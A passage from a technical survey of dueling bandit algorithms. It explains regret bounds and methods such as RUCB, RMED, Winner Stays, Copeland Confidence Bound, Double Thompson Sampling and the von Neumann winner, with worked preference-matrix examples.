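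Zoghi and colleagues count the regret of a duel as the average of A's two leads, half the strong regret of the previous section. Writing ε(j) for A's lead over arm j and ε_max for its largest lead, they prove

expected regret ≤ constant + Σ 2α(ε(j) + 4ε_max)/ε(j)² × ln T, summed over the other arms,

for α above 1. This is O(K log T) and matches the lower bound of Yue and colleagues when all leads are equal. The constant still contains a term for every pair, so with many arms and few rounds, RUCB may not yet behave like a K log T algorithm. A lead that is much smaller than the largest one is also more costly here than in the bound for Interleaved Filter.

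Unlike the earlier algorithms, RUCB does not require T in advance. Interleaved Filter ends with a permanent choice, so its confidence intervals depend on T. RUCB uses the current round t instead and never commits permanently to one option, so its regret bound holds at every round. An operator who doesn't know how long a system will run could restart the older algorithms with increasingly long horizons, but repeating the exploration each time raises the regret to the order of (log T)².

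In simulations with the ranking functions, Zoghi and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times for up to 4.5 million duels. RUCB ended with less than half the average regret of Condorcet SAVAGE. The regret of Beat the Mean was still growing linearly at the end.

### How many duels it takes to dismiss an arm

A learner can stop worrying about an arm once it is sure that the arm is not the Condorcet winner, and one convincing defeat is enough for that. Komiyama and colleagues calculated how much evidence this takes. Suppose arm i beats arm j with probability p < 1/2. The KL divergence between this duel and a fair coin is

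d(p, 1/2) = p log(2p) + (1 − p) log(2(1 − p)).

If the two arms were really an even match, the chance of a record as bad as i's after N duels would be roughly e^(−N d(p, 1/2)). A learner with logarithmic regret can afford to be wrong with a probability of only about 1/T, so it needs about

N = log T / d(p, 1/2)

duels between i and j before it can dismiss i. The exact theorem covers every algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on all matrices with a Condorcet winner. It also lets evidence from several stronger opponents add up.

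In the three-arm example with T = one million, an arm that wins 40% of its duels with A needs about 686 of them. C loses to B so badly that about 38 duels between those two are enough. Each of them has twice the regret of a duel between A and C, 0.1 against 0.05, but dismissing C through B adds only about 4 to the total regret, compared with 34 through A. B loses only to A, so its dismissal must cost 34. The general lower bound adds up the cheapest option for every inferior arm:

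regret ≥ log T × Σ min [ε(1, i) + ε(1, j)] / [2 d(p(i beats j), 1/2)],

where the minimum is over the arms j that beat i, and the inequality holds in the limit of large T. Komiyama and colleagues also show that the bound stays the same if the learner knows that the arms have a total order. Giving up that assumption therefore costs nothing in the leading term.

Their algorithm, *Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence* (RMED), uses the bound to decide which arms to keep playing. For each arm, it takes every opponent against which the arm has won at most half its duels, multiplies the number of duels with that opponent by d(observed win rate, 1/2), and adds up the results. The sum, I, measures the evidence that the arm is not the Condorcet winner. RMED keeps playing an arm as long as its I exceeds the lowest I of any arm by no more than log t plus an allowance that depends on K. In the records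 from round 500, A has I = 0, B has 4.8 and C has 4.6 + 8.2 = 12.8. With the allowance used in the experiments, the threshold is about 6.2 + 0.9 = 7.1, so B stays in play and C does not.

The simplest version, RMED1, mostly compares arms with the apparent Condorcet winner. This is optimal if the winner is also the opponent that rules out each other arm with the least regret, as it was for the six search functions. RMED2 estimates the best opponent for each arm as it runs. Komiyama and colleagues prove a matching upper bound for a variant that fixes these opponents after an initial phase and requires T in advance. They only conjecture the bound for RMED2 itself.

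They tested the algorithms on several matrices, including one based on the preferences of 5,000 people in Japan among 16 types of sushi, where fatty tuna was the Condorcet winner. RMED1 had less than half the regret of RUCB on every matrix except an artificial one. In that matrix, arm 1 beats each of three others with probability 0.6, but those three beat each other in a cycle with probability 0.9, so comparing them with each other rules them out with much less regret than comparing them with arm 1. RMED2 did far better there. On 16 ranking functions from a Microsoft dataset, though, choosing the ideal opponents lowered the bound by less than 1.2%.

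*Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (2025) extends the lower bound to learners that can observe both rewards and duels. It concludes that they should explore each inferior arm using only the kind of feedback that leads to less regret.

### Winner Stays

The logarithm in these bounds comes from measuring strong regret. Under weak regret, duels that include the best arm add no regret, so a learner can keep testing that arm indefinitely. Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, used this to bound the total weak regret by a constant, however long the algorithm runs.

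Their algorithm, *Winner Stays*, scores each arm by its wins minus its losses. It always duels the two arms with the highest scores, breaking ties in favor of the arms that just played. With three arms, the first duel leaves the winner at +1 and the loser at −1. The winner then plays the third arm, which is still at 0, until one of them reaches +2 and the other −1. This completes the first round, and the arm at +2 starts the next one as the incumbent.

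In each later round, the incumbent plays the other arms in turn. Each time it beats an arm, its score rises by one and that arm's score falls by one. By the start of round 5, the incumbent has 8 points and the others have −4. To replace it, a challenger must reach 9 points, which takes 13 more wins than losses. The incumbent needs only one more win than losses to finish the match.

This is the *gambler's ruin* problem from probability theory, where one player has 13 coins and the other has one. If the incumbent is the better arm and wins each duel with probability 0.6, it loses the match with probability at most (0.4/0.6)¹³, or about 0.5%. By round 10, this bound is about 0.001%. These probabilities shrink geometrically, so the expected total number of duels without the best arm is finite.

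Chen and Frazier count a weak regret of 1 for each such duel. With a Condorcet winner and K arms, their bound is

K/(2q − 1)² + qK²/(2q − 1)³,

where q is the smallest win probability above 1/2 anywhere in the matrix. For the three-arm example, q = 0.6 and the bound is 750 duels. If B beat C only 51% of the time, it would jump to about 580,000, even though A's own chances would be unchanged. With a total order, the dependence on K improves to K log K.

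In a simulation with 50 arms, where the better arm won each duel with probability 0.8, Winner Stays found the best arm after about 500 duels. The weak regret of RUCB was still growing almost linearly over the period shown. A second version of Winner Stays, designed for strong regret, adds pauses in which the current winner duels itself, each longer than the last by a fixed factor. Its strong regret grows like K² + K log T, but the right factor depends on q, which the user doesn't know.

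### Using an ordinary bandit algorithm

All of these algorithms were designed for duels. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) instead converts the dueling problem into one that the many existing algorithms for numerical rewards can solve. It returns to the stronger assumption that every arm has a utility and the link function is linear, and proves regret bounds for two such conversions.

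An ordinary bandit algorithm can choose one arm of each duel and receive a reward of 1 if that arm wins, but the reward also depends on the opponent. If the opponent keeps changing, an arm's average reward changes too, and the usual guarantees no longer apply.

*Doubler* solves this by holding the opponent's strategy fixed for a while. It divides time into epochs of 2, 4, 8, … duels. Within an epoch, the left arm comes at random from a fixed list, and the ordinary algorithm learns which right arm wins most often. The next list consists of all the right arms it has just played. If m is the average utility of the current list, a right arm y has an expected reward of

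(1 + u(y) − m)/2.

Because m is the same for all arms, the arm with the highest utility also has the highest reward, and each epoch is an ordinary bandit problem. Restarting the algorithm in every epoch adds a factor of log T to the regret, so UCB, which has logarithmic regret on its own, has regret of order log² T inside Doubler.

For algorithms whose regret grows like a power of T, the conversion increases regret by only a constant factor. This makes Doubler useful for infinite sets of arms. If utility is a linear function of an arm's features, Doubler's regret is roughly √T, compared with T^(3/4) for Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, which allows a wider class of utilities.

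*MultiSBM* is for finite sets and avoids the extra logarithm. It runs K copies of an ordinary algorithm, one for each possible left arm. The current left arm's copy chooses the right arm and learns from the result. That right arm then becomes the left arm of the next duel. Each copy's rewards are stable because its left arm is always the same.

Ailon and colleagues prove that for large T, the K copies together have regret of the same order as a single UCB algorithm, including its dependence on the differences in utility, rather than K times as much. The more often the best arm appears on the right, the more often it is on the left in the next round, so its own copy soon handles most of the duels. In their simulations, a third conversion, sparring, performed best, but they had no proof for it. A later variant in *Dueling Bandits* (2022) cut the regret of MultiSBM by about half in experiments.

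### When no arm beats all the others

The regret in this section measures the shortfall against the Condorcet winner. If no arm beats every other, this regret is undefined and the bounds don't apply, but the algorithms still run. We can tell from their rules what they would do if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, as in the earlier example with three users.

Once the duels showed that every arm loses to another, RUCB's pool would be empty. With a Condorcet winner, an empty pool is temporary, and RUCB responds by drawing the champion at random from all K arms. In a cycle, it would keep doing this indefinitely, dueling each random champion against the arm that beats it. Little is lost here because the three arms are equally good. But in the six-arm matrix where A's chance against C was 0.48, A's narrow loss would be enough to make the weakest arm, F, the champion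 in about a sixth of all rounds.

RMED would be less wasteful because it compares the evidence against each arm with the evidence against the others, so it would concentrate on arms that lose only narrowly. However, Komiyama and colleagues excluded matrices without a Condorcet winner from their experiments.

Winner Stays would keep changing its incumbent. An incumbent that wins only a third of its duels with some challenger loses the match at least half the time, no matter how large its lead in points. But a larger lead takes more duels to overcome, so each incumbent would tend to last longer than those before it.

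Doubler would keep moving around the cycle, because it looks for the best reply to a list of its own past choices. If the list is mostly A, the best reply is C. In the next epoch the list is mostly C and the best reply is B, and after that it is A again. The same can happen even when a Condorcet winner exists. In the artificial matrix from Komiyama and colleagues' tests, arm 1 is the Condorcet winner and beats each of the three cycling arms with probability 0.6, but the best reply to each of those arms is another of the three, which wins with probability 0.9. Doubler needs a utility because only then is the same arm the best reply to every opponent.

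A learner for such matrices needs another definition of the best arm. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa, 2016) uses the Copeland winner and adapts both the lower bound and RMED to it.

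## 2013–2021: Copeland and Borda winners when no option beats every other

RUCB, RMED and Winner Stays all depend on a Condorcet winner. Zoghi and colleagues calculated that a random subset of any size from the 64 ranking functions in the RUCB experiments had a Condorcet winner with a probability above 0.97. In two papers from 2015, simulations of a different kind of search engine user gave a different result.

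### How often a winner is missing

*Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) and *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) both used a Microsoft dataset in which experts had judged how relevant documents were to search queries. The dataset yields 136 simple rankers, each sorting documents by one feature, such as PageRank. A click model, a program that imitates a user, clicks on interleaved lists according to the experts' judgments. Zoghi and colleagues simulated 400,000 comparisons for each of the 9,180 pairs of rankers. For every set size from 1 to 136, they drew 10,000 random sets of rankers and counted how many had a Condorcet winner.

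The share of sets with a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the sets grew, and the full set of 136 had none. Dudík and colleagues found the same decline.

The result depends on the click model. Both teams simulated an "informational" user, who wants to learn about a broad topic and keeps reading after finding a good document. With a "navigational" user, who tends to stop at the first relevant document, or a "perfect" user, who inspects every document, the full set does have a Condorcet winner. *Relative confidence sampling for efficient on-line ranker evaluation* (2014) used the perfect user, and Zoghi's *Dueling Bandits for Online Ranker Evaluation* (2017) describes the chance of a Condorcet winner in that earlier experiment as generally very high. Dudík and colleagues considered the informational user more realistic.

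Zoghi and colleagues suspect that cycles are more likely to appear when users read more of the list. Martin Gardner described such cycles for dice in 1970. In one example, the first die has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, the second has 1, 6 and 8, and the third has 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. All three dice average 5, but the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. A ranker resembles such a die because its quality varies from query to query, so cycles can arise even if all users agree on what a good result is.

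Simulated clicks on single-feature rankers are weak evidence about real users and complete search systems. Amazon's later comparison of ten complete systems found no significant cycle. But an operator can't check in advance whether a Condorcet winner exists, and algorithms that rely on one can perform badly without it. On a set of five rankers with no Condorcet winner, RUCB's regret relative to the ranker that beat the most others grew linearly.

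### Counting victories or averaging them

Tanguy Urvoy and colleagues had already introduced two alternatives from voting theory to the field in 2013. The *Copeland score* of an arm is the number of other arms it beats with probability above 1/2. The *Borda score* is its average probability of beating the other K − 1 arms. A Copeland or Borda winner is an arm with the highest score of that kind. At least one winner of each kind always exists, though ties are possible.

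The following matrix has no Condorcet winner, and the two scores lead to different choices:

| Row beats column | A | B | C | D | E | Copeland score | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.45 |

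A is the Copeland winner because it beats three arms, though only narrowly. B loses to A and E but is the Borda winner because it beats C and D by large margins. The two kinds of winner often differ, and in the sets that Zoghi and colleagues sampled from the 136 rankers, they overlapped only 51% of the time.

A Condorcet winner beats all K − 1 other arms, so it is always the only Copeland winner. The Borda winner can be a different arm, as in the three-arm matrix of the previous section. In the RUCB paper, Zoghi and colleagues argued that an operator should still prefer the Condorcet winner, because users would choose it over the Borda winner.

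Counting victories is sensitive to small errors in the win probabilities, as an example from Zoghi shows. One arm beats each of three others with probability 0.51. The second arm beats the third every time but loses to the first and the fourth. If a learner knows the win probabilities only to within 0.1, either the first or the second arm could be the Condorcet winner. The winner's probability of beating the third arm exceeds one half by 0.01 if the winner is the first arm, and by 0.5 if it is the second. An error of 0.1 in the win probabilities can reverse many narrow victories at once, but it changes a Borda score by at most 0.1. Zoghi chose the Copeland winner mostly because earlier papers on dueling bandits had used it, and did not claim that it was the best generalization of the Condorcet winner. Duplicate arms can change both the Copeland and the Borda winner, an objection that led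 Dudík and colleagues to propose the von Neumann winner.

Each score has its own regret. Divide Copeland scores by K − 1 so that they also run from 0 to 1. For a duel between x and y, the regret is then

regret = best score − (score of x + score of y)/2

with Copeland scores for *Copeland regret* and Borda scores for *Borda regret*. (Zoghi and colleagues use twice this value for Copeland regret.) In the example, a duel of A against itself has a Copeland regret of 0 and a Borda regret of 0.10. A duel of B against itself has a Copeland regret of 0.25 and a Borda regret of 0. No algorithm can keep both low on this matrix, so the operator has to decide what "best" means before choosing one.

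### Copeland Confidence Bound

SAVAGE, an algorithm Urvoy and colleagues introduced in 2013, can search for either the Copeland or the Borda winner. It treats every unknown win probability as a variable, samples the variables evenly, and drops a variable once its exact value can no longer affect the answer. Komiyama and colleagues point out that the Copeland version in effect compares all pairs on the order of log T times, so its regret grows like K² log T.

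Most of these comparisons are unnecessary. Suppose the best of 136 rankers loses to only one other. A learner can rule out each of the 135 rivals by finding two rankers that beat it, which takes 270 pairs instead of 9,180. *Copeland Confidence Bound* (CCB), from the 2015 paper by Zoghi and colleagues, uses this idea. It keeps a confidence interval for every win probability, as RUCB does, and proceeds as follows in each round:

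1. Count how many opponents each arm might beat, given its intervals, and how many it almost certainly beats. These are its optimistic and pessimistic Copeland scores.
2. Pick a *candidate* from the arms with the highest optimistic score. Usually favor arms on a shortlist, which an arm has to leave when its optimistic score falls below another arm's pessimistic score.
3. Set aside the arms that almost certainly beat the candidate, since dueling them would add little information. From the rest, pick the opponent with the highest optimistic chance of winning.
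4. Duel the two arms. If the candidate has no undecided matches left, duel it against itself.

RUCB discards a potential champion after one clear defeat, whereas CCB keeps a candidate that has lost as long as no other arm could have a better record. In the five-arm example, A eventually has three clear victories and one clear defeat, while every other arm has at least two clear defeats, so CCB pairs A with itself.

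These steps alone would give a regret of order K² log T. As in RUCB, old results slowly become uncertain again, so a weak arm can return as a candidate. CCB would then have to test it against up to K − 1 opponents to dismiss it. To avoid this, CCB keeps a list for each dismissed arm of opponents shown to beat it, with one more opponent than the Copeland winner has losses. For B in the example, the list is A and E. When B returns, CCB picks its opponent from this list half the time, and confirming both defeats is enough to dismiss B. In a quarter of all rounds, CCB skips the usual steps and duels a pair from the lists whose result has become uncertain.

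With C for the number of Copeland winners and L for the number of losses each of them has, the expected regret is

O((K² + (C + L) K log T) / Δ²).

If C and L stay small as K grows, as they generally did for the sampled rankers, the bound is O(K² + K log T). The K² term no longer grows with time, so the long-run rate is K log T, as in the Condorcet case.

The gap Δ leaves out many close matches that do not affect the result. In the example, it does not matter whether C or D is better, since each already loses to A and B. If the bound depended on the closest match in the whole matrix, it would be about 1,400 times as large for the full set of 136 rankers. The theorem requires that no two arms tie exactly. Zoghi and colleagues consider this realistic because two complex ranking systems are unlikely to be indistinguishable.

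In simulations, CCB had the lowest regret of all the algorithms tested on the set of five rankers where RUCB failed. On a similar set with a Condorcet winner, CCB did slightly better than RUCB, so pursuing the more general goal did not visibly hurt performance there.

### Scalable Copeland Bandits

The constant K² can still dominate in practice. Zoghi and colleagues give the example of Bing, which ran 200 experiments concurrently. With 200 arms, K log T is smaller than K² until log T reaches 200. If a learner had run one duel per nanosecond since the beginning of the universe, log T would be only about 61.

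*Scalable Copeland Bandits* (SCB) removes the K² term by turning Copeland scores into rewards for an ordinary bandit algorithm:

1. To "pull" arm a, draw a random opponent b and duel the two until it is clear which is better.
2. Record a reward of 1 if a is better and 0 otherwise. The average reward of a is its Copeland score divided by K − 1.
3. Give these rewards to an elimination algorithm, which drops arms whose average is clearly too low.
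4. When one arm remains, duel it against itself until the current epoch ends, then start again with a longer epoch.

The epochs last 4, 16, 256, 65,536, … duels, each the square of the one before. Squaring T doubles log T, so the search in each epoch takes at most about twice as many duels as the previous search, and all the searches together take about twice as many as the last. If each epoch were instead only twice as long as the one before, the total would be on the order of (log T)².

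Only a few arms can have nearly perfect records, which keeps the search short. Suppose m arms each lose to at most d others. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs among them, and each pair produces one loss. The m arms have at most md losses in total, so m(m − 1)/2 ≤ md, which gives m ≤ 2d + 1. For any K, at most three arms can have one loss or none, and at most 21 can have ten or fewer. The remaining arms lose more often to random opponents, so the elimination algorithm needs fewer pulls to reject them.

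The expected regret of SCB is

O(K (L + log K) log T / Δ_min²),

or O(K log K log T) for small L. Here Δ_min is the smallest distance of any win probability from 1/2. SCB may spend many duels on two poor arms that are almost evenly matched, while CCB can recognize that their match doesn't matter. Zoghi and colleagues therefore recommend SCB only for large numbers of arms. In a simulation with 500 arms, where three Copeland winners beat each other in a cycle and had 498 victories each, SCB had much lower regret than CCB.

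### The least regret possible

CCB is designed to prove that every other arm has a worse record than the Copeland winner. A learner can manage with less evidence, because it only has to find one Copeland winner. In the five-arm example, four results are enough. A beats B, C and D, so A has at most one loss and B, C and D each have at least one. If C beats E, then E has at least one loss too, and no arm has a better record than A.

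Komiyama and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a lower bound. Consider any set of results that, if reversed, would give another arm a better record than the apparent winner. The learner must collect enough duels from these pairs to make such a mistake unlikely:

Σ (number of duels for the pair) × d(win probability, 1/2) ≥ log T,

where d is the KL divergence from the lower bound for RMED. There is one such condition for each set of results that could change the winner. The least regret that satisfies all of them at once is the lower bound, which holds in the limit of large T for any algorithm that performs well on every matrix. It does not increase with the number of Copeland winners, and only in some cases does it increase with their number of losses.

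Giving up the Condorcet assumption can still raise the regret. In the artificial matrix of the previous section, if a Condorcet winner is guaranteed to exist, a learner can rule out the three cycling arms by comparing them only with each other. Without that guarantee, it also has to check arm 1's own results, which takes many more duels because those results are closer to even.

Komiyama and colleagues' algorithm *CW-RMED* matches the lower bound for large T, but they did not know how to compute its choices efficiently, so they offered a faster variant, *ECW-RMED*. On sets of 16 rankers from the Microsoft data, the constant in front of log T averaged about 670 for the optimal bound, 730 for ECW-RMED and 880,000 for CCB. These constants come from theoretical bounds, and CCB's actual regret was much lower than its bound suggests. In one simulation with search rankers, ECW-RMED had less than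 a third of the regret of the other algorithms.

### Double Thompson Sampling

Huasen Wu and Xin Liu introduced *Double Thompson Sampling* in 2016. It builds on William Thompson's 1933 idea of choosing each option as often as it seems likely to be the best. For every pair, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the unknown win probability, starting from a uniform one. If an arm has won 14 of 25 duels against another, a random draw from this distribution is below 1/2 about 28% of the time. After 140 wins in 250 duels, the figure is about 3%. The algorithm therefore explores uncertain pairs more, without an explicit bonus.

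In each round, the algorithm draws a complete preference matrix from these distributions. Like CCB, it considers only the arms with the highest optimistic Copeland score, and it picks the one with the most victories in the drawn matrix. It then makes a second, independent set of draws for the matches against this first arm and picks as the opponent the arm with the highest drawn chance of winning, excluding arms that almost certainly beat the first. The second set of draws matters because the first arm was chosen for its good results in the first set, which may have been lucky.

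Wu and Liu proved a regret bound of O(K² log T) for Copeland winners in general. They improved it to O(K log T + K² log log T) when there is a Condorcet winner, and in many cases when there isn't. *MergeDTS* (2018) proposes a method for hundreds or thousands of rankers, but still describes Double Thompson Sampling as the state of the art for small numbers of arms.

### Borda winners and changing preferences

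Finding a Borda winner seems easier. As Zoghi and colleagues noted in the RUCB paper, an ordinary bandit algorithm can find one by choosing one arm of each duel and drawing the opponent at random. The chosen arm's average reward is then its Borda score. But this does not by itself give low Borda regret, because the random opponent is often a poor arm and its score counts for half of the regret. Even if the algorithm always chose the Borda winner, its regret would grow linearly.

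*Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2021) studies this problem when the preference matrix can change every round, even in the way worst for the learner. It compares the learner with the single arm that has the highest average Borda score over all T rounds. Borda scores suit changing preferences because an arm's average Borda score equals its Borda score in the average matrix. Copeland scores don't have this property, since a few large victories can outweigh many narrow defeats once the matrices are averaged.

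The algorithm, *Dueling-EXP3*, gives each arm a weight and draws both arms of a duel independently, with probabilities q that depend on the weights. It also mixes in some uniform exploration. If x beats y, x receives a credit of

1 / (K q(x) q(y)),

and otherwise it receives nothing. The algorithm then raises the weights of arms with more credit. A pair that it rarely draws earns a large credit when it does appear, which exactly compensates for its rarity. On average, the credit of an arm is its chance of beating a uniformly random arm, including itself, and this puts the arms in the same order as their Borda scores. The uniform exploration keeps q(y) from becoming so small that a single duel could distort the weights.

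Saha and colleagues prove that the expected regret is of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. A simpler strategy, for a matrix that stays fixed, shows where the exponent comes from. The learner spends m rounds on random duels, then plays the arm with the best record. Exploration adds regret proportional to m. It leaves an error of about √(K/m) in the estimated Borda scores, which can add regret of about T√(K/m) over the remaining rounds. The two terms balance when m, and therefore the regret, is of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3).

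They also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. The problem is this hard even when preferences stay fixed. For example, suppose half of the arms are strong and half are weak. Strong arms tie with each other, and all but one of them beat weak arms with probability 0.9. The remaining strong arm is slightly better and beats weak arms with probability 0.9 + ε. Duels between strong arms add almost no regret, but they give no information about which one is best. Finding it requires duels between strong and weak arms, and each of those adds a fixed amount of regret.

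To find the special arm, the learner needs about 1/ε² such duels for each strong arm, with a total regret of order K/ε². If it does not search for the special arm, its regret is about εT. When ε is about (K/T)^(1/3), both regrets are of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3). With ten arms and a million rounds, this is about 21,500, compared with about 3,200 for √(KT), the corresponding rate for ordinary bandits with changing rewards. If the best arm's lead in Borda score is at least some fixed Δ, Saha and colleagues obtain a regret of order K log T/Δ², so the T^(2/3) rate applies only when the lead can be arbitrarily small.

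Weak regret avoids the problem because it counts only the better arm of each duel, so a uniformly random opponent can provide information about Borda scores without adding to the regret. Hilgendorf (2018), in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, combined such an opponent with an ordinary bandit algorithm for rewards that change over time and proved a bound of O(√(KT log K)) on weak Borda regret.

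## 2015: the von Neumann winner, a randomized choice that always exists

Condorcet, Copeland and Borda winners are all single arms. Dudík and colleagues proposed a winner that is a random choice among arms. In rock-paper-scissors, every move loses to another, but a player who picks each move a third of the time wins as often as they lose, whatever the opponent does. A *von Neumann winner* is a random choice that wins at least as often as it loses against every arm. Every preference matrix has one, even if it has no Condorcet winner.

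### Definition

Write m(a, b) for the margin of a over b, and w(a) for the probability of choosing arm a. The probabilities w form a von Neumann winner if

Σ w(a) m(a, b) ≥ 0 for every arm b, summed over all arms a.

The sum is the average margin over b of an arm drawn according to w. If it is at least zero, the drawn arm has at least an even chance of beating b, over the randomness of both the draw and the duel. An opponent that also picks arms at random cannot do better than the best arm it uses, because its average result lies between the results of those arms.

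In rock-paper-scissors, every margin is +1, 0 or −1. If r, p and s are the probabilities of choosing rock, paper and scissors, the condition against rock is p − s ≥ 0, since paper beats rock and scissors loses to it. Against paper it is s − r ≥ 0, and against scissors it is r − p ≥ 0. These conditions give p ≥ s ≥ r ≥ p, so each probability is 1/3. The same calculation applies to Condorcet's three users, whose preferences form a cycle with equal margins of 1/3.

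Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, gives a cycle with unequal margins. Two voters rank A over B over C, two rank B over C over A, and one ranks C over A over B. A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.8, and C beats A with probability 0.6. The margins are:

| Row over column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |

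Each column gives one condition:

- against A: 0.2 w(C) − 0.2 w(B) ≥ 0, so w(C) ≥ w(B)
- against B: 0.2 w(A) − 0.6 w(C) ≥ 0, so w(A) ≥ 3w(C)
- against C: 0.6 w(B) − 0.2 w(A) ≥ 0, so 3w(B) ≥ w(A)

This means that 3w(B) ≥ w(A) ≥ 3w(C) ≥ 3w(B), which is possible only if all three quantities are equal. The von Neumann winner therefore assigns probability 3/5 to A and 1/5 each to B and C.

B wins by the largest margin and is the Borda winner, but it gets only a fifth of the draws. C loses to B so heavily that, when the opponent plays B, the mixture needs three draws of A to make up for each draw of C. In any cycle of three arms, each arm's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two.

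If there is a Condorcet winner, it is also the only von Neumann winner. All other arms have a negative margin against it, so a distribution that sometimes plays one of them would lose to it on average.

### Why one always exists

The proof treats the preference matrix as a game. Two players each choose an arm, possibly at random, without seeing the other's choice. The first player receives the margin of its arm over the second player's, and the second player loses the same amount, so the game is *zero-sum*.

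The matrix of margins is *skew-symmetric*, meaning that m(b, a) = −m(a, b). Swapping the players only changes the sign of the payoff, so neither side has an advantage. If both players use the same probabilities, the average payoff is zero, because the draws (a, b) and (b, a) are equally likely and their payoffs cancel.

Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, uses this fact to show that the value of such a game is zero:

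1. Suppose the first player has to announce its probabilities in advance. The second player can copy them, so the first cannot guarantee itself an average payoff above zero.
2. Now suppose the second player has to announce first. The first player can copy, so it can always get at least zero.
3. John von Neumann's *minimax theorem* of 1928 implies that the order of the announcements makes no difference to the payoff that the first player can secure. This payoff, the *value* of the game, is at most zero by step 1 and at least zero by step 2, so it is exactly zero.
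4. Some distribution w therefore guarantees the first player an average payoff of at least zero against every opponent, including one that always plays the same arm b. This is the inequality that defines a von Neumann winner.

Step 3 requires randomization. If the players of rock-paper-scissors had to announce a fixed move, whoever went first would always lose.

If both players use a von Neumann winner, the average payoff is zero and neither can gain by switching, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, in any equilibrium of this game, each player could get zero by copying the other, so both must be getting zero. Since neither can do better by deviating, each player's strategy is a von Neumann winner. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) identifies this equilibrium with the one that Nash learning from human feedback seeks when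 there is no penalty for leaving the reference policy.

### Two arguments against the Copeland winner

Dudík and colleagues consider the von Neumann winner a more natural generalization of the Condorcet winner than the Copeland winner. Their first argument is that a Copeland winner can lose to an arm that isn't one. They give this matrix of margins:

| Row over column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Copeland score | Borda score |
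|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.95 | 2 | 0.44 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.54 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.95 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.43 |

(Dudík and colleagues also count an arm's duel with itself in its Borda score, which changes the numbers slightly but not the order.)

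Arm 4 is both the Copeland and the Borda winner. It also ranks first under a third method, in which a walker keeps moving from arm to arm and is more likely to move to arms that often beat the current one. The walker spends 21.7% of the time at arm 4, more than at any other arm. But arm 4 loses to arm 1 in three out of four duels.

The von Neumann winner plays arms 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/3 each and never plays arm 4. Its average margins are the averages of the first three rows:

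| Opponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.017 |

It ties with the three arms it uses and narrowly beats the other two. A von Neumann winner always ties with the arms it uses, because it cannot lose to any of them, and if it beat one of them on average, it would have a positive average margin against itself, which is impossible.

The concepts also disagree on the five-arm matrix of the previous section, where A is the Copeland winner and B is the Borda winner. The von Neumann winner plays B, C and E with probabilities 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7, and never plays A.

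The second argument is about duplicates. Dudík and colleagues describe a matrix in which three strong arms, called rock, paper and scissors here, beat all the others. The strong arms also form a cycle, in which each beats one of the other two with certainty. If there are five weak arms, each strong arm has six victories, five over weak arms and one over another strong arm, so all three are Copeland winners.

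Now add an exact copy of rock, which ties with the original. Paper beats both, so it gains a victory. Scissors loses to both, so it gains a defeat. Since there are now ties, one can define the Copeland score in several ways:

| Copeland score | Rock and its copy | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victories | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Victories plus ties, including the tie with itself | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Victories minus defeats | 5 | 6 | 4 |

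Scissors is no longer a Copeland winner under any of these definitions, and paper is the only winner under two of them, even though the quality of the options hasn't changed. The Borda winner has the same weakness, because a second rock makes a random opponent more likely to be one that paper beats.

The von Neumann winner still plays paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each. Rock and its copy can split the remaining 1/3 in any proportion, so there are now many von Neumann winners, but adding the copy doesn't change the total probability of playing rock. Voting theorists call this property *independence of clones*. It is especially useful when the arms are rules for choosing an action, as they are later in the paper, because many rules in a large set may always behave identically.

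### How many arms the winner uses

A learner with a von Neumann winner has to keep a list of arms and their probabilities and draw from it in every round. In principle, this list could include all the arms. To measure its length in practice, Dudík and colleagues sampled over a million preference matrices of various sizes from the Microsoft search data, with the same simulated "informational" user as in their test of the Condorcet assumption. The vast majority of the von Neumann winners included one or three arms, fewer than 0.03% included five, and none included more.

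Brandl proves that a unique von Neumann winner always uses an odd number of arms. A von Neumann winner ties with each arm it uses, so its probabilities solve a system of linear equations whose matrix is the skew-symmetric table of margins for those arms. Such a system always has a nonzero solution if the number of arms is odd, but usually has none if the number is even. When a system with an even number of arms does have a nonzero solution, it has infinitely many.

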